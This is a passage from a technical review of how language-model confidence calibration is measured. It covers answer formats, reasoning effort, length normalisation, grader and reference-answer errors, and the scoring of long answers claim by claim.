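| GPT-4o mini | 8% / 0.75 → 47% / 0.32 | 47% / 0.43 → 70% / 0.16 | 81% / 0.10 → 88% / 0.07 |
| Llama 3 70B | 13% / 0.76 → 56% / 0.24 | 45% / 0.46 → 73% / 0.14 | 83% / 0.07 → 91% / 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% / 0.81 → 44% / 0.36 | 31% / 0.59 → 59% / 0.28 | 67% / 0.22 → 79% / 0.11 |

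Calibration improved in 25 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. Chhikara took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives, and concludes that options can reduce overconfidence in models too. But options also make questions easier. A model that knows the answers to a share *a* of the questions, and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, has an accuracy of

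$$a + \frac{1-a}{4}.$$

The next table applies this to the averages over all nine models. Its last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE. This sum equals the mean confidence if a model is overconfident at every confidence level, and is otherwise an upper limit on it.

| Dataset | Accuracy: free / options | Accuracy expected from guessing | ECE: free / options | Accuracy plus ECE: free / options |
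|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% / 53% | 34% | 0.70 / 0.27 | 0.82 / 0.80 |
| FaVIQ | 43% / 69% | 57% | 0.48 / 0.19 | 0.90 / 0.87 |
| TriviaQA | 79% / 87% | 84% | 0.13 / 0.07 | 0.92 / 0.95 |

On SimpleQA, accuracy rose by 41 points while the implied confidence fell by only about 2. If confidence had stayed at 0.82, the accuracy gained from blind guessing alone would have lowered the ECE from 0.70 to 0.48, and the full rise in accuracy would have lowered it to 0.29, close to the measured 0.27. Nearly all the improvement in ECE therefore came from higher accuracy, and about half of it came from blind guessing. For individual models, the implied change in confidence ranged from −9 to +9 points.

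The models' average confidence stayed near 80% with or without answer options, though it should have risen considerably with their accuracy when options were given. A model with no idea of the answer should have a confidence near 0% for a free answer and 25% for a choice among four. The 80% happened to be closer to the models' accuracy when there were options.

The rest of the gain in accuracy presumably comes from recognising the right answer or ruling out wrong ones. The size of the gain varies with the type of answer. With answer options, GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA questions about people rose from 29% to 83%, and on questions about places from 44% to 74%. People were harder than places to recall but easier to pick from a list. GPT-4o mini may also have written less convincing wrong answers for people, although a manual check of more than 500 questions found the wrong options plausible.

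The two exceptions were GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on TriviaQA, where ECE rose slightly. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated their confidence on easy questions. That cannot be the whole explanation for GPT-4o, whose ECE was 0.083. It was right 95.6% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.044, and the rest must have come from underconfidence on some answers. The prompt may have contributed, because its worked examples gave a confidence of 91 for Paris as the capital of France and 87 for Oregon as the state between Washington and California. A model that copied this scale would look underconfident on any dataset where it was right 95% of the time.

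### Long scientific answers

Many reasoning tests combine listed options with long worked answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* evaluates four methods of estimating confidence in this setting. The researchers collected 685,000 responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models on seven datasets, from school arithmetic to GPQA's expert science questions. They sampled ten responses to each prompt and applied every method to the same responses, so differences between the methods cannot come from differences in the responses.

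A separate experiment on up to 20 models measured the probability that each assigned to the labels A, B, C and D. The ECE was higher on GPQA and on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K than on MMLU, which mostly tests factual recall. Instruction tuning made calibration worse in most model families, but not in Mistral's. Many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one label, whether or not it was right.

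The calibration of reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their label probabilities were as extreme as those of ordinary tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options as they reasoned, and their probabilities were more spread out and about as well calibrated as those of base models, or better. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but could not test it because the developers do not publish the details.

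On the long responses, only agreement between samples worked well:

- Stated confidence was uninformative except for a slight improvement in reasoning models, clearest in gpt-oss on the hardest datasets.
- P(True) was close to 1 for most answers in many models. It relies on the probability of a single label, so it has the same weakness as the label probabilities.
- Claim-conditioned probability, which multiplies a confidence for each token, fell towards zero because the responses were so long.
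- Answer consistency rose with accuracy across models and datasets.

The last result may not contradict the finding that worked solutions disturb calibration, because the two studies score different things. Nakkiran and colleagues assign one confidence to each question and grade the most common answer. The scientific benchmark assigns a confidence to each response and grades each one. Suppose six of ten responses to a problem reach the right number and the other four reach four different wrong ones. Under the first method, confidence is 0.6 and accuracy is 1, so the model is underconfident by 40 percentage points. Under the second, six responses have a confidence of 0.6 and four have 0.1. Mean confidence is then 0.40 and accuracy is 0.60, so the model is underconfident by only 20 points.

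Question format also matters. On the multiple-choice datasets, the models judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect, rather than choosing one, and consistency measured how often samples agreed on that judgement. Samples agree more easily when there are only two possible verdicts than when the answer is open. Three of every four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would be perfectly consistent and right 75% of the time.

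The paper's main summary statistic, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, is also weaker evidence of calibration than it may appear. The correlation is 1 whenever accuracy rises in a straight line with confidence, even if accuracy goes only from 40% to 60% as confidence goes from 0 to 1. The paper also includes calibration plots and ECE, and consistency did best on these. The evidence that consistency beats the other three methods is strong, but it does not establish that consistency is equally well calibrated on open questions.

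### Reasoning models on recall and reasoning tests

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) for their confidence on five datasets. The models were fairly well calibrated on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They were poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, which tests recall, but also on GPQA and on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several unstated steps.

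The division between recall and reasoning therefore does not explain these results, but accuracy explains them better. Across the five datasets, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini, nearly as strong for DeepSeek and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude. A model that states the same high confidence on every dataset would have a correlation of exactly −1, and these models usually stated confidence above 85%. Claude's confidence varied more with its accuracy, and it was the best calibrated of the four overall.

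Recall and reasoning questions did differ in how longer reasoning affected calibration. Mei and colleagues compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in Claude and o3-mini. On GPQA, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5% compared with low effort. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and the ECE increased. More reasoning can correct a calculation, but it can rarely supply a fact the model never learned. It may instead give the model more reasons to believe its first guess. On questions the models got wrong at every level of effort, the ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

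Checking the reasoning had a different effect from extending it. In another experiment, a fresh copy of the model checked the reasoning for flaws and stated a new confidence in the original answer. This improved the calibration of DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 nearly doubled.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of recall versus reasoning, since SimpleQA was the only dataset without listed options. A cleaner test would give the same models recall and reasoning questions of equal difficulty, each with and without options.

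### Which answer the confidence refers to

It is doubtful whether a single confidence score can suit all these formats. Suppose that on each of many similar problems, a model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and three particular wrong answers with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The remaining 0.2 is spread over many other answers. The right confidence depends on what the benchmark grades:

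| What the benchmark grades | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| One free answer | 0.40 |
| One choice among the right answer and the three wrong ones, in the same proportions | 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50 |
| The most common of 50 free answers | Close to 1 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. The same definition of calibration can apply throughout only if the confidence refers to the answer that the benchmark grades. The share of samples that agree, 0.4, is the right confidence for one free answer, somewhat low for a choice from the list and far too low for the vote. If researchers use that score for all three, the model will look calibrated on one benchmark and underconfident on the others.

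## Answer length, grading and wrong reference answers

The wording of an answer affects the confidence assigned to it, and the grader determines whether the answer counts as correct. Token-probability methods assign lower confidence to long answers than to short ones, and graders that compare words often mark long correct answers wrong. Wrong reference answers lower measured accuracy further, especially on benchmarks where models are nearly always right.

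### Length and token probabilities

If a model gives every token a probability of 0.95, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.77 and a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.36. Suppose 77% of the model's answers are correct on each of two datasets, but one prompt asks for a phrase of about 5 tokens and the other for a full sentence of about 20. The model then looks calibrated when it writes phrases and underconfident by about 40 points when it writes sentences.

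Length normalisation, which takes the *L*-th root of the answer's probability, gives 0.95 in both cases. This removes the difference between the datasets, but the model now looks overconfident by 18 points on both. *MARS* (2024) notes that normalised scores do not form a probability distribution. Suppose a model can write one one-token answer with probability 0.5 and two two-token answers with probability 0.25 each. All three have a normalised score of 0.5, so the scores sum to 1.5. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) adds that a normalised score is no longer the probability that the model samples the answer.

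Normalisation can also hide a doubtful word, especially in longer answers, and probably did so on MACE. If one token has probability 0.05 and all the others have 0.99, the normalised score is 0.54 for 5 tokens and 0.85 for 20. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) found that normalisation helped in all but one of its tests on translation and speech recognition, and suggests this effect as the likely reason for the exception.

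*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) shows that normalisation can reverse the length bias. When the researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summaries and school mathematics, uncertainty based on the whole sequence's probability rose with length, while the two normalised scores fell. To correct for length, they fit a straight line to uncertainty as a function of length and subtract it. If quality also changes with length, they fit a second line to keep that part of the trend.

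The second line is necessary because length can be a real sign of error. On the mathematics problems, longer solutions were less often correct, probably because harder problems need more steps. *TokUR* (2025) found on three sets of mathematics problems that length alone was a competitive predictor of correctness, and that normalising for length lowered the AUROC of two methods. Length matters less for short factual answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models* found that normalisation had only small and inconsistent effects on short answers to questions about images.

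Another approach compares two probabilities of the same text, so that length and unusual wording affect both. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measure how probable a claim *y* is after a prompt that describes a factual statement, *q*<sub>1</sub>(*y*), and after one that describes a false statement, *q*<sub>0</sub>(*y*). Their confidence is

$$c = \sigma\!\left(\log q_1(y) - \log q_0(y) + \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\right),$$

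where *σ* is the function that turns log-odds into a probability and *π*<sub>1</sub>/*π*<sub>0</sub> is the ratio of true to false claims expected in advance. They normalise both log-probabilities by length. The table gives the averages over translations of the same true and false claims into eight languages.

| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole claim | 0.129 | 0.567 |
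| Perplexity (length-normalised) | 0.477 | 0.644 |
| Contrast between the two prompts | 0.115 | 0.689 |

Normalisation improved the ranking of claims. The high ECE of perplexity is less informative, because Srey and colleagues had to rescale perplexity to between 0 and 1, and the ECE depends on how this is done.

### Different names for the same answer

If a model gives "Lionel Messi", "Leo Messi" and "Messi" probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25, a token-probability method reports a confidence of at most 0.40, although all three names refer to the same person and their probabilities add up to 0.95.

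Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, use decision theory to explain why confidence should belong to the meaning. If every wrong answer costs the user the same and wording makes no difference, the best response is the most probable meaning. The chance that this response is wrong is

$$u = 1 - \max_k q_k,$$

where *q<sub>k</sub>* is the total probability of the *k*-th semantic class. In the Messi example, *u* is 0.05. A calculation over single wordings gives 0.60, so a user who follows it will reject an answer that is almost certainly right.

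The loss is larger on datasets whose answers can be written in many ways. In SimpleQA, 33% of the answers are dates and 24% are people. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and grouped the answers by matching strings, so "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" would count as different answers. Grouping by meaning could only raise the frequencies they report, so o1-preview, which looked close to calibrated on this measure, might be somewhat overconfident.

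Grading also depends on which alternative names a dataset accepts. *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (2021) explains that TriviaQA answers are Wikipedia entities, and that any alias of the entity counts as correct. Natural Questions answers are short passages that annotators marked in Wikipedia articles, so the list of accepted wordings is less complete.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, graded the answers of several systems both by hand and by word matching, which checks whether a reference answer appears in the response. GPT-4's accuracy on TriviaQA was 90.2% by hand and 82.1% by word matching. On Natural Questions it was 78.8% by hand and 61.8% by word matching. If GPT-4's mean confidence had equalled its hand-graded accuracy on both datasets, word matching would have made it look overconfident by 8 points on TriviaQA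 and 17 on Natural Questions.

Exact matching is stricter still. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) had people judge answers to 301 questions from Natural Questions. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. With 64 example answers in the prompt, it scored 33.9% and 75.8%. The examples mostly taught the model to write in the style of the reference answers, but exact matching would make them seem to improve its calibration greatly.

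Kamalloo and colleagues also classified 493 correct answers that exact matching had rejected, taken from 12 systems. Half expressed the same meaning as the reference in different words, 21% answered questions that call for a list, and 15% gave a different level of detail, such as a year instead of a full date. Another 14% were rejected because the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong.

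### How grader errors affect AUROC

These errors shift accuracy and can also change which method of estimating confidence looks best. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods and found that their ranking changed with the grader. They had four models with about 7 billion parameters answer each question in one short sentence, and changed only the grader. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SimpleQA and SQuAD, a set of questions about given passages. The seven graders included measures of word overlap, comparisons of numerical representations of the texts, and language models that judge whether the answer matches the reference.

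Their proof starts from AUROC's definition as the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one. Let *r*<sub>1</sub> be the share of accepted answers that are truly correct and *r*<sub>0</sub> the share of rejected answers that are truly wrong. Take one accepted and one rejected answer. If the grader is right about both, the pair counts as it should. If it is wrong about both, the pair counts in reverse. If it is wrong about one, both answers are correct or both are wrong, and the confidence score puts the accepted one first half the time. This last step requires that the grader's errors have nothing to do with the confidence score. The result simplifies to

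$$AUROC_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (r_1 + r_0 - 1)\bigl(AUROC_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr).$$

The factor *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>0</sub> − 1 is the same for every method. If it is positive, unrelated errors move all the scores towards 0.5 without changing their order, apart from chance variation in small samples.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025) gives a simpler formula for the AUROC measured with a grader that flips each grade with probability *p*: (1 − 2*p*) × true AUROC + *p*. This agrees with the formula above when half the answers are correct, and a 10% flip rate then lowers an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74. The same grader can make discrimination look much worse on an easy dataset. If 90% of the answers are correct, the same flip rate means that half of the answers marked wrong are actually correct,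 and the measured AUROC falls to 0.65.

If the grader's errors do depend on something that also affects the confidence score, the order of the methods can change. Answer length is the clearest case. Many graders compute a word-overlap score (F1) from the share of the answer's words that match the reference and the share of the reference's words that the answer contains. If an answer of *n* words contains all *m* words of the reference in order, this score is

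$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{m+n}.$$

If the reference answer is "Shylock", the answer "Shylock" scores 1, but "Launcelot Gobbo is the servant of Shylock" scores only 0.25. Kuhn and colleagues, among others, used a threshold of 0.5, which rejects any answer that contains the reference but is more than three times as long.

Suppose a model gives ten short answers of 2 tokens and ten long ones of 12 tokens, and half of each group is correct. Every token has probability 0.95, so sequence probability is 0.90 for short answers and 0.54 for long ones, correct or not. A consistency method assigns confidence 0.8 to eight correct answers (four short, four long) and two wrong ones (one short, one long), and 0.2 to the rest. The grader accepts only the five short correct answers.

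| Method | True AUROC | Measured AUROC | True ECE | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Sequence probability contains no information about correctness here, but it now ranks first on measured discrimination because it gives low confidence to the long answers that the grader wrongly rejects. Its ECE still gets worse because these rejections also lower measured accuracy.

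Santilli and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Answer length alone, used as an uncertainty score, was competitive with established methods under the word-overlap graders but came last under the model graders. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and small classifiers trained on hidden states also changed with the type of grader. Their prompt asked for full sentences, which probably made the bias stronger than it would be with one-word answers.

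Researchers can make a method look better, even unintentionally, by choosing a grader that favours it. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each method ranked in the top three on their question-answering datasets. A score based on the least probable token did so 13% of the time under an average of several model graders, and 50% of the time under the most favourable grader. For answer length, the figure rose from 31% to 56%. The 31% suggests that length may sometimes be a genuine sign of error, even with good grading.

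### Model graders and their limits

The main argument for model graders is that they agree better with people. Santilli and colleagues had four people judge each of 450 answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave to questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, 150 per dataset. The two model graders agreed best with the human judges. One was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B with a written instruction, and the other was AlignScore, a small model trained to compare texts. Neither depended much on answer length.

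A word-overlap grader did nearly as well when it required the answer to contain every word of the reference and ignored any other words. That rule does not penalise length, but it would accept an answer that names several people as long as one is right. The performance of the other word-overlap graders depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold differed between datasets.

Results still depend on which model grades the answers. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024), the probability that an 8-billion-parameter base model assigned to its short answers had an AUROC of 0.68 when the answers were graded by word overlap, 0.78 with one model grader and 0.72 with another. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing AUROC separately with several graders and instructions and averaging the results. Using four graders roughly halved the random variation in their estimates,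 but averaging does little to correct mistakes that all the graders share.

A more serious problem arises when the same model grades the answers and supplies the confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a P(True) of 0.9 and 70 are correct. If it repeats its mistakes when grading and marks 20 of the 30 wrong answers as correct, measured accuracy is 90%. The model then looks perfectly calibrated although it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Santilli and colleagues warn of this risk, but expect it to be limited because model graders make few errors. The problem could affect Tian and colleagues' results for GPT-4, which was also one of their graders.

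The reference answer should prevent such mistakes, but the grading model can ignore it. Wang and colleagues describe a question about the first chief minister of West Bengal with the reference answer "Prafulla Chandra Ghosh". GPT-3.5 accepted "Dr. Bidhan Chandra Roy", possibly because it relied on its own knowledge. Kamalloo and colleagues found 47 wrong answers from InstructGPT that contained unsupported statements. InstructGPT accepted 30 of them when grading, while GPT-4 accepted 9. But InstructGPT scored its own shorter answers, written with examples in the prompt, 8 points lower than humans did, so self-grading does not always inflate accuracy. Current graders should make fewer mistakes than these older ones, but the shared-error problem is not specific to these models.

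A dataset can also elicit responses that fit none of the grader's categories. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) used approximate string matching, which counts a request for clarification as a wrong answer. Such requests made up 4.0% of Gemma 2 2B's responses on PopQA, where several people may share a name, but at most 0.4% on TriviaQA. Estienne and colleagues labelled a subset of TriviaQA answers by hand instead of grading automatically.

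### How label errors change calibration

Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to ignore their own knowledge and judge only whether an answer meant the same as the reference. A grader that agrees perfectly with these annotators can therefore still reject a true answer if the reference is wrong.

Let *α* be the rate at which the benchmark marks correct answers wrong, and *β* the rate at which it marks wrong answers correct. Both include mistakes by the grader as well as faults in the references. If true accuracy is *p*, measured accuracy is

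$$p' = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\beta.$$

With *p* = 0.95, *α* = 0.10 and *β* = 0.02, this gives 0.855 + 0.001 = 0.856. A calibrated model with a mean confidence of 0.95 then looks overconfident by more than 9 points. The same error rates do less harm on harder datasets:

| True accuracy and mean confidence | Measured accuracy | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.856 | 0.094 |
| 0.60 | 0.548 | 0.052 |
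| 0.30 | 0.284 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 0.108 | −0.008 |

Most answers to hard questions are wrong, so there are few correct ones to mark wrong by mistake. Label errors therefore counteract the usual pattern of better calibration on easy datasets. The formula also applies to each confidence bin if *α* and *β* are the same in every bin. High-confidence answers then look overconfident, while answers with confidence below about 0.17 look slightly underconfident.

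Researchers who know the two rates can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

$$p = \frac{p' - \beta}{1 - \alpha - \beta}.$$

*SALUS* (2026) uses the same correction to estimate how many tasks are faulty in benchmarks for writing database queries. It uses 200 hand-checked tasks to estimate the error rates of an automatic auditor, then corrects the auditor's count for the whole benchmark. It estimates that 37% of tasks in the November 2025 version of the BIRD benchmark are faulty, with an interval from 30% to 43%. The width of that interval suggests that a small hand-checked sample gives only a rough correction. The correction also adjusts the average without identifying which grades are wrong, so AUROC needs corrected grades or a separate correction.

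Label errors can hide a model's real failures as well as make correct answers look wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks to reduce errors and ambiguity. Leading models at the time still failed some elementary mathematics problems. In the original sets, these failures had been hard to distinguish from label errors.

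### Error rates in the main benchmarks

The published rates count different faults, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Benchmark | Fault counted | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer changes over time or is clearly faulty | 62 of 2,000 (3.1%) |
| Natural Questions | Answer changes over time or is clearly faulty | 590 of 3,610 (16.3%) |
| SimpleQA | Fault found when a third person answered | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |

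The first two rows show how many questions Wang and colleagues removed before grading. Most of the questions removed from Natural Questions probably had answers that change over time, since Pletenev and colleagues' classifier put 18% of the benchmark in that category. The counts also exclude reference answers with certain factual errors, which Wang and colleagues kept and used for grading.

Two people agreed on each reference answer in SimpleQA. Wei and colleagues then had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader rejected 56 of those answers. Of these rejections, 15 were grader mistakes, 13 were the third person's mistakes, and 28 came from ambiguous questions, contradictory sources or questions with several correct answers. Leaving out the third person's mistakes, the benchmark rejected 43 of 987 acceptable answers, which suggests an *α* of about 4% for careful human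 answers. The check would miss any error that all three people copied from the same source.

A newer benchmark, *ListQA* (2026), has a similar measured error rate of 1.7% (interval 0.8% to 3.2%). Most of its faults were also ambiguous questions.

A strict grader can make *α* much higher for model answers. In the comparison of hand grading with word matching, GPT-4's scores imply that word matching marked at least 9% of its correct answers wrong on TriviaQA and 22% on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, changing the grader would therefore have removed more error than correcting the reference answers.

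### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Haas and colleagues found more faults in SimpleQA than the 3% estimate suggests. They removed repeated questions, including most of the 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and balanced the topics, which left 1,218 questions. They then compared the sources for each answer and dropped 145 of those questions (12%). Of these, 101 were ambiguous or had conflicting answers, and 44 had numerical answers that differed by more than 5% between sources.

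Part of the difference may arise because Haas and colleagues preferred questions that three leading models had all failed, and a wrong reference makes a question look difficult. Suppose 3% of references are wrong, and all three models fail every question with a wrong reference and 45% of the others. Wrong references then make up about 6% of the questions that all three fail. Selecting questions that models fail can therefore increase the share of wrong references in a benchmark. Haas and colleagues also used a broader definition of a fault, so the two rates would differ even for the same questions.

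The remaining corrections concerned precision. Some references gave a full date when the question called for only the month and year, or the reverse. For numbers, the original grader required a match to the last significant figure of the reference. The new references give an acceptable range, usually within 1% for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, while small counts still need an exact match. For example, the reference for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, and the answer 8,333 changed from wrong to correct.

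This step directly tests the effect of grading, because the 1,073 questions stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's main score, which is close to its plain accuracy, rose from 56.5 to 58.4. If its confidence stayed the same, its measured overconfidence would fall by about 2 points. Dropping the questions with conflicting sources had already raised the score from 54.0 to 56.5, but that step also changed the set of questions.

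Haas and colleagues also rewrote the grader's instructions. To find unclear cases, they graded each response ten times at a high temperature and read the responses whose grades varied most. Under the new instructions, the grader ignores information beyond the direct answer. A response that lists several candidates counts as an attempt only if it settles on one.

The corrected set probably contains few wrong references. Models with search tools score almost perfectly on it, which would be impossible if many references contradicted what a search finds. A reference could still be wrong if it repeats an error from the web pages the models read.

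## Long answers made of many claims

Researchers score a long answer, such as a biography, by splitting it into claims and giving each claim a confidence and a grade. Their choices at each step can change the measured calibration even when the text stays the same.

### Splitting an answer into claims

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to split long answers into claims. One example in their instructions splits a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims. Three of them give one fact in increasing detail: Collins was a command module pilot, he was one for Apollo 11, and he was one for Apollo 11 in 1969. If a model named the wrong mission, that one mistake would make two of these claims false. Texts full of names and dates also yield more claims that could be wrong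 than general descriptions do.

Calibration depends on the size of the unit graded. Bouchard and colleagues also graded whole sentences, which are harder to get entirely right than single claims. In biographies written by five models, an average of 72% of claims but only 44% of sentences passed. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.16 by claim and 0.40 by sentence, while that of a consistency method rose only from 0.12 to 0.15. Because the texts were the same, this comparison nearly isolates the effect of the unit, although the researchers removed opinions from the claims and not from the sentences.

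Each claim must also make sense alone. Readers can't check "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" unless they know which film it refers to. Two of the researchers read 410 claims from 15 answers to see how well the splitting worked. One claim misstated the original answer, 13 needed more context, and three claims were missing, so splitting probably added little error here.

### Checking claims against sources

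FActScore checks each claim against the Wikipedia page of the person described, so it can miss support found elsewhere. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The biography correctly states that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but only the film's page confirms this. Three people with full internet access checked 786 claims from biographies. FActScore agreed with their majority verdict on 70% of the claims, while a method that also searched the web for claims missing from Wikipedia agreed on 89%.

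Such gaps in the source inflate measured overconfidence, as wrong reference answers do. The effect is probably larger for subjects with little written about them, where models also make more real mistakes. A benchmark of obscure people can therefore make a model's real overconfidence look larger than it is.

### Confidence when samples omit a claim

Consistency methods have to decide what silence means. Suppose a biography contains a claim about a prize, and the model writes ten more biographies of the same person. Four mention the prize, one contradicts the claim, and five say nothing about it. The confidence is 0.4 if silence counts against the claim, and 0.8 if it does not count at all:

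$$\frac{4}{4+1+5} = 0.4, \qquad \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8.$$

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compares both rules on three benchmarks. Bios has prompts for biographies of 500 people of varying fame, LongFact has 1,140 questions on 38 topics, and WildHallu has 7,917 subjects taken from users' conversations with chatbots. The table gives the ECE and AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

| Confidence in a claim | Bios | LongFact | WildHallu |
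|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, silence counts against the claim | 0.100 / 0.831 | 0.085 / 0.773 | 0.111 / 0.820 |
| Agreement, silence ignored | 0.374 / 0.642 | 0.126 / 0.585 | 0.219 / 0.654 |
| Stated on a scale from 0 to 10 | 0.268 / 0.711 | 0.035 / 0.669 | 0.053 / 0.798 |

Counting a claim's absence from a sample as evidence against it works better on all three benchmarks, so a model evidently tends to repeat claims it is confident in and omit those it is unsure of. But a sample may also omit a true claim because there were many other true things to include. Agreement between samples then understates how likely the claim is to be true, as it does when a question has several correct answers. In the experiment, agreement was lowest in the middle of the answers. The researchers suggest that openings and endings contain general remarks that recur in every sample, while the middle covers details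 that vary.

Which method is better calibrated depends on the benchmark. Agreement has a much lower ECE than stated confidence on Bios but a higher ECE on the other two, although its AUROC is higher on all three. The low ECE of stated confidence on LongFact doesn't show that it separates true claims from false ones, because uniformly high confidence also gives a low ECE when most claims are true.

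A third approach turns each claim into a question and samples short answers to it. Bouchard and colleagues explain that this fails for many claims because correct answers can disagree. For the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, the obvious question is what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. On biographies, the best version of this approach had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.65, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for checking whether the sampled texts support the claim.

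### Scoring by claim or by answer

Suppose a model gives every claim a confidence of 0.85. It writes 60 claims about a famous person, of which 54 are true, and ten about an obscure person, of which four are true. There are at least three reasonable ways to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Method | Calculation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all the claims | 0.85 − 58/70 | 0.02 |
| Bin the answers by mean confidence | 0.85 − (0.90 + 0.40)/2 | 0.20 |
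| Average the gaps of the two answers | (0.05 + 0.45)/2 | 0.25 |

Pooling gives the famous person six times the weight of the obscure one, so the pooled score mostly reflects the good biography. The second method, the usual ECE at the level of answers, gives both people equal weight, but one answer's underconfidence still offsets part of the other's overconfidence. The third method prevents this offsetting, but with real answers it also counts chance variation as miscalibration, especially when the answers are short.

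Refitting the confidence to the pooled average would not help much. If the model gave every claim a confidence of 0.83, the pooled gap would disappear, but confidence would still be off by 7 and 43 points on the two biographies. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) reports this pattern in experiments where standard recalibration greatly reduced the overall error but left confidence poorly calibrated for claims about some groups of people.

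Scoring by answer can also hide calibration errors. Suppose every answer has equal numbers of claims with confidence 0.9 and 0.5, and 70% of each kind are true. The ECE is 0.20 when computed over claims but zero when computed over answers, because each answer's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* finds that errors are generally larger by claim, and concludes that models which look well calibrated by answer can do poorly on single claims. For the Brier score, much of this difference is arithmetic. In an answer with *n* claims, with confidences *c<sub>i</sub>* and outcomes *z<sub>i</sub>*,

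$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)\Bigr)^2 \;\leq\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2.$$

The left side is the squared error of the whole answer, and the right side is the average squared error of its claims. With equal weights, the Brier score by answer therefore can't be higher than the Brier score by claim. For Llama 3 8B on Bios, the agreement method scored 0.178 by claim and 0.033 by answer, but we can infer little from this drop about how good its confidence is. The ECE can be higher by answer than by claim, as the two biographies show, so its fall from 0.100 to 0.056 is more informative.

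### Dependence between claims

Claims about the same person tend to be true or false together, since a model has a lot of information about some people and almost none about others. The biographies in Bouchard and colleagues' study had about 4.5 claims per sentence. If each claim were independently true with probability 0.72, roughly 0.72<sup>4.5</sup> = 23% of sentences would be entirely true, but 44% were graded as true. Overlapping claims and a more lenient sentence grader could explain some of the difference.

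This makes a benchmark smaller than it looks. If claims within an answer have a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* claims in answers of *n* claims each carry about as much information about average accuracy as

$$\frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 12,000 claims from 500 biographies are worth only about 2,100. To estimate the chance error in an ECE, researchers should therefore resample whole answers instead of claims.

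One false claim could also lead a model to make others. Zhao and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o with 183 biographies. Within a biography, neighbouring errors had a correlation of only about 0.1, and errors further apart had almost none. The researchers then put a factual mistake in the first sentence, such as a wrong date of birth, and let the model continue. Accuracy in that sentence fell from 97% to 83%, but in the rest of the text it stayed at 91%. A wrong profession might cause more errors than a wrong date of birth, which has little bearing on later claims.

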